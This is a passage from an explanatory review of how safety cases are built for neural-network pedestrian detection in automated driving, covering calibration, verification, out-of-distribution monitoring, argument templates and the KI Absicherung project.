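The improvement in calibration also calls for some caution. To calculate the error, the researchers group predictions by confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the differences. Every group counts equally, however few pixels it contains, so a change in a small group can greatly affect the result. The paper also gives two different starting values for what appear to be the same four single networks, 0.065 in one comparison and 0.194 in another. Merging lowered the error in both comparisons.

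The effect also depends on the network design. With HRNet, another of the three, recall on BDD100K rose by 1.56 points while calibration hardly changed. The gains are also small compared with the drop in performance under unfamiliar conditions. The single DeepLabV3+ networks had a mean IoU of 61.14% on BDD100K but 23.32% on night-time images from another dataset. Merging two of them raised the night-time figure to 23.78%.

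### Formal verification and out-of-distribution detection today

Formal verification has advanced a good deal since 2020, when Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger wrote that it did not scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For an object detector, it settled 66 of 72 problems, proving in each case that at least one box will still identify the object after any small disturbance to the image.

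However, the detector was a much reduced version of a well-known model, and its input images were 52 by 52 pixels, or about 8,000 numbers, compared with six million for a two-megapixel camera. For small traffic-sign classifiers, the winning tool solved 36 of 45 problems, all by finding a disturbance that changed the answer, and no tool proved any case robust. The tools also make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The organisers still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem. Even a flawless proof of this kind covers only small changes to one image, so it cannot establish that a network will recognise pedestrians nobody has photographed.

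In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) consider exact proofs infeasible for segmentation networks and offer statistical guarantees instead. They draw random disturbances, observe the outputs, and calculate a range that will contain the output for, say, 99% of further disturbances of the same kind. Their method works on full-sized networks and street scenes. But an attacker could deliberately search for a disturbance in the remaining 1%.

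In 2021, Houben and colleagues found that most out-of-distribution detection methods judged whole images and that hardly anyone had studied the task thoroughly for object detectors. Some newer work concerns trajectory prediction, which forecasts how other road users will move. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a stricter limit on false alarms, the car drives longer before the monitor detects that the forecasts have become unreliable.

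The detection delay also depends on the information the monitor has in advance. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the delay was 8.2 time steps when the monitor had an exact model of the new conditions and 12.4 when it had none, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. Having no model is more realistic, since nobody has modelled the unfamiliar situations. Trajectory forecasts are also easier to check during driving than pedestrian detections. A moment after each forecast, the car can observe where the other vehicle went and measure the error, but it has no correct bounding boxes to compare with a pedestrian detector's output.

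## Building a safety case, and how later work used the paper

Sämann and colleagues envision a safety case that moves from safety goals to the requirements derived from them, and then to evidence, some of it statistical and some from the design process. The argument includes both the network's known weaknesses and the safety mechanisms meant to reduce them.

For the woman in the dark coat, the goal might be that the car avoids every pedestrian collision that braking could prevent. One requirement derived from that goal would be a minimum detection rate for darkly dressed people within 40 metres at dusk. Test results on images of such scenes would be statistical evidence, and records showing that the team specified, collected and labelled enough of these images would be process evidence.

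The paper contains no worked example. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger don't formulate a safety goal, derive requirements, set a threshold for any metric or explain how to weigh a test result against a process record. They do distinguish mechanisms that reduce the network's weaknesses from mechanisms elsewhere in the car that keep the network's errors from causing a failure. A safety case needs both, but their list of mechanisms includes nothing for the planning software or the brakes.

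### Fewer weaknesses and fewer failures

In their conclusion, Sämann and colleagues equate reducing the weaknesses with increasing safety. This holds only if fewer weaknesses lead to fewer errors, and fewer errors lead to fewer failures. They describe the first step as automatic in a caption, but they stress that not every error leads to a failure, which makes the second step less certain.

Suppose a network misses 100 pedestrians in a test, 90 of them far from the car and 10 close to it. After retraining, it misses 60, 40 far away and 20 close. An ordinary count would show 40% fewer errors, even though the network now misses twice as many of the people the car is most likely to hit.

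The effect of an error also depends on the other sensors. If a camera network and a lidar network each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If they miss the same people, for instance in heavy rain, the figure is 1%. A better score for the camera network alone doesn't show whether the two networks miss the same people.

The equation holds under a narrower condition. A mechanism makes the car safer if it removes at least some errors that would have caused failures and does not add new errors elsewhere, slow the network down or make the network's errors coincide with those of another sensor. Engineers would have to show this for each mechanism, and a lower error count alone is not enough.

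### A template with four insufficiencies

Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues (2020) followed with *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, which proposed a template for the part of a safety case that is specific to neural networks. Its example is a pedestrian detector that controls emergency braking. Schwalbe reprinted the full text in her 2022 dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, and put her own contribution at more than half.

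The researchers cite the strategy for their definition of an insufficiency but group insufficiencies differently, into four categories: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. The last three can directly cause dangerous errors. Black-box nature harms the safety case indirectly, because engineers cannot inspect what the network has learned. With this grouping, explainability no longer has to fit the strategy's causal chain.

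The table shows roughly where the five categories went. The researchers do not translate one list into the other themselves.

| Category in the strategy | Place in the template |
|---|---|
| Generalization | Simple performance issues, such as poor detection in rain after training on few rainy images |
| Robustness | Instability under slight disturbances |
| Explainability | Black-box nature |
| Plausibility | No insufficiency of its own, but plausibility checks monitor the output |
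| Efficiency | Left out |

Incorrect internal logic has no direct counterpart among the five. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from biased data to report a pedestrian below every traffic light. Tests at crossings might never expose this, because people often stand there.

The researchers derive three goals from the insufficiencies that directly cause errors. They draw them in goal structuring notation, a standard type of diagram that breaks goals down into subgoals and evidence:

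1. The network performs well enough overall and in every safety-critical subset of situations, for example with people of different ages, partly hidden people or bad weather.
2. The network represents the relevant concepts internally and draws the right conclusions from them. Engineers can formally verify rules that they specified beforehand, or extract the network's own rules and inspect them.
3. The network's behaviour stays stable under slight disturbances that could realistically occur.

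For the woman at dusk, engineers would first measure detection rates for darkly dressed people in poor light. They would then check that the network responds to her head and limbs rather than to a nearby traffic light. Finally, they would add slight noise to the image and see whether the network still detects her.

Schwalbe and colleagues recommend combining evidence from three sources: the development process, protective mechanisms in the running system, and verification and validation. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, since traffic is too varied to specify fully and a passed test may hold only for very similar images. Good development practice could not make up for this, because there was little field experience with neural networks in automated driving.

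The template makes the argument more concrete than the strategy did, but it still lacks numbers. The researchers do not say what detection rate is sufficient, and they leave the contribution of each method to future work. They also leave out redundancy, which partly determines how dangerous a missed pedestrian is. They cite the strategy for active learning, in which developers choose the most informative images for labelling, and for domain randomization, which randomly varies the appearance of training scenes, although the strategy mentions neither.

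### How much evidence is enough

In 2021, other safety researchers raised two objections to arguments of this kind. First, engineers cannot show that they have dealt with every insufficiency if their list is probably incomplete. Second, even for a known insufficiency, nobody knows which metric value is good enough. Their example was neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised. No practical experience or data showed how much coverage would make a network safe enough for a given use.

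These researchers also count the strategy among the papers that map existing methods to challenges. The Bosch paper by Willers and colleagues does this, but Sämann and colleagues explicitly left the mapping to future work.

The critics traced both problems to a missing or unclear definition of acceptable risk. They proposed splitting the safety case near the top into two claims. The first is that the system meets a numerical risk target with a stated level of statistical confidence. The second is that its developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, meaning they keep adding safety measures as long as the improvement justifies the cost.

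The safety case needs both claims. A network that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best that developers can reasonably achieve, but a car that passes ten stop signs a day would still misread one about every three weeks. Conversely, developers who have met their target might stop there, even though an inexpensive further measure would prevent more accidents.

The numerical target could come from a comparison with human drivers, or from a rule that a new product may add only very little to existing death rates. Developers would then check it on test data that they had not used to build or improve the network. If a network has an error rate of p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without an error is

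(1 − p)ⁿ

If the limit is one error in 200, and developers accept a probability of at most 0.0001 of approving a network that is no better than this, they need about 1,840 tests without an error. For a limit of one error in a million, they need about 9.2 million.

This approach replaces the question of which metric value is enough with a clear calculation, but it still faces a form of the completeness problem, because the calculation holds only if the test data represent the conditions in which the car will drive. Sämann and colleagues saw no solid way to measure whether they do. The critics also leave open how to derive a target for one network from a target for the whole car. They concede that evidence on how well safety measures work is limited, and suggest collecting more while the systems are in use.

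Fleet statistics count crashes directly, so there is no need to infer a car's safety from the performance of one component. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, publishes comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. They are evidence about the whole service on the roads where it operates, but they do not isolate the effect of the pedestrian detector. A manufacturer also cannot collect this data before its cars are on the road, so it needs another kind of argument for the first launch.

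### Linking concerns to pass-or-fail requirements

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues tried to make the evidence easier to judge. Their table lists each safety concern with the development stage at which it arises, a requirement that engineers can answer with yes or no, and a metric or measure that supplies the evidence. Engineers can filter the table by stage to see which concerns still lack evidence.

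Their example is a driverless regional train's neural network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. The table below simplifies four of their ten entries, with accuracy measured as mean intersection over union (IoU).

| Concern | Stage | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Data preparation | People have reviewed more than x% of the labels | Inspection report |
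| Inaccurate labels | Data preparation | Accurate and inaccurate training labels lead to nearly the same accuracy | Comparison of two networks |
| Synthetic data | Data preparation | Accuracy is nearly the same on real and computer-generated images | Comparison of test results |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Accuracy stays above a set limit in each specified condition | Tests on altered images |

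The label requirements show how the method works. One person might mark only the metal rails as track, while another includes the whole track bed, so the team first needs a written definition and a test of whether its labellers know it. To find out how much the remaining mistakes matter, engineers train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately altered ones, and test both versions on accurately labelled images. If the difference in accuracy is below a limit chosen in advance, the requirement is met.

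To assess synthetic data, Schnitzer and colleagues compare both a network's accuracy and its internal activity on real and computer-generated images. They don't rely on accuracy alone because it depends heavily on the chosen datasets. If the activity patterns differ too much, they regard the synthetic images as questionable, even if the accuracy is the same.

One requirement calls for a written justification that a team of experts has approved, rather than a measurement. It concerns adversarial attacks, which the researchers excluded because the project's risk analysis had rated their likelihood as negligible. By contrast, Pavlitska and colleagues rated robustness as a high security risk for cars in every scenario they examined. A yes-or-no answer to a requirement may therefore depend on a judgement that other experts would not share.

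The numerical requirements also give their limits only as symbols, such as x and ε, so interdisciplinary teams have to choose the values for each application. Schnitzer and colleagues report no test results for the track detector, so the case study illustrates the method but does not show that it makes a train safer. They warn that rigid thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, and they acknowledge that addressing all the concerns does not produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. Of the two claims proposed in 2021, their table mainly helps support the claim that developers have managed the risks carefully.

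They build on the Bosch list and cite the survey that Sämann co-wrote and a chapter that Hüger co-wrote, but they do not cite the 2020 strategy. The same research community clearly influenced them, but there is no evidence that this paper did.

### The results of KI Absicherung

The research project behind the strategy ended in June 2022. *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, a statement Fraunhofer IAIS published for the final event, reports that the project created an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument, but does not announce a certified pedestrian detector. The institute was the project's deputy leader, so this is the participants' own assessment.

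Nagel describes the work behind this consensus in more detail in Valeo's final report. For the example function, the partners began with a dangerous situation in which the car does not brake although a pedestrian is inside the critical zone for its current speed. They then worked back to the circumstances that could lead to this and derived requirements for the network.

In the project's last six months, it was still unclear how these requirements related to the known weaknesses of neural networks. To connect them, Valeo described each dangerous scenario by its causes, triggering event and possible consequences, and derived a requirement from that description. The causes include weaknesses of the network, so meeting the requirement should also reduce those weaknesses. This method closely resembles the causal chain in the 2020 strategy. But "triggering event" was also a term in the SOTIF standard,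 so the resemblance does not prove that the team took the idea from the paper.

In the first half of 2021, the partners had also decided that their three separate strategies for collecting evidence were not promising enough. They switched to working groups that each combined several methods around a common theme, such as a single safety concern. Nagel names groups on "Brittleness of DNNs" and "Unreliable Confidence Information". Both names match entries on the Bosch list, which suggests that this list influenced the later work more than Sämann's five categories did.

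Valeo contributed to the group on brittleness and tested a way to express how strongly the evidence supports a goal. It used Dempster-Shafer theory, which describes evidence by a range of probabilities instead of a single value. For example, the probability that a detector copes with fog might lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the width of the range shows how much remains unknown. Valeo applied the method to two networks, each with two types of disturbance at three strengths. The method shows how uncertain the argument is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

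Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project's results would go to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and to ASAM, an industry standards organisation. Nagel says that Valeo and other partners were involved in writing ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024. The project may therefore have influenced the specification, but these links do not show that the strategy paper itself did.

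A successor project is now developing its method on the same example, a pedestrian detector, in three use cases of increasing complexity. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, and runs from March 2025 to February 2028. Valeo is a partner again, and the consortium also includes the testing company TÜV AI.Lab and Germany's federal road research institute. The partners want to cover the function's whole life, including monitoring on the road, and to integrate ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800. They aim to provide a basis for official approval, which the first project's example argument had not provided.

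The strategy paper's influence is easier to trace in research publications. Works that cite it include Schwalbe's argument template, the expanded list of concerns by Abrecht and colleagues and, most recently, the risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues. They cite it mainly for definitions and categories. Several of the citing authors had worked in KI Absicherung themselves, so these citations are weak evidence of how far the paper's ideas spread beyond the project.
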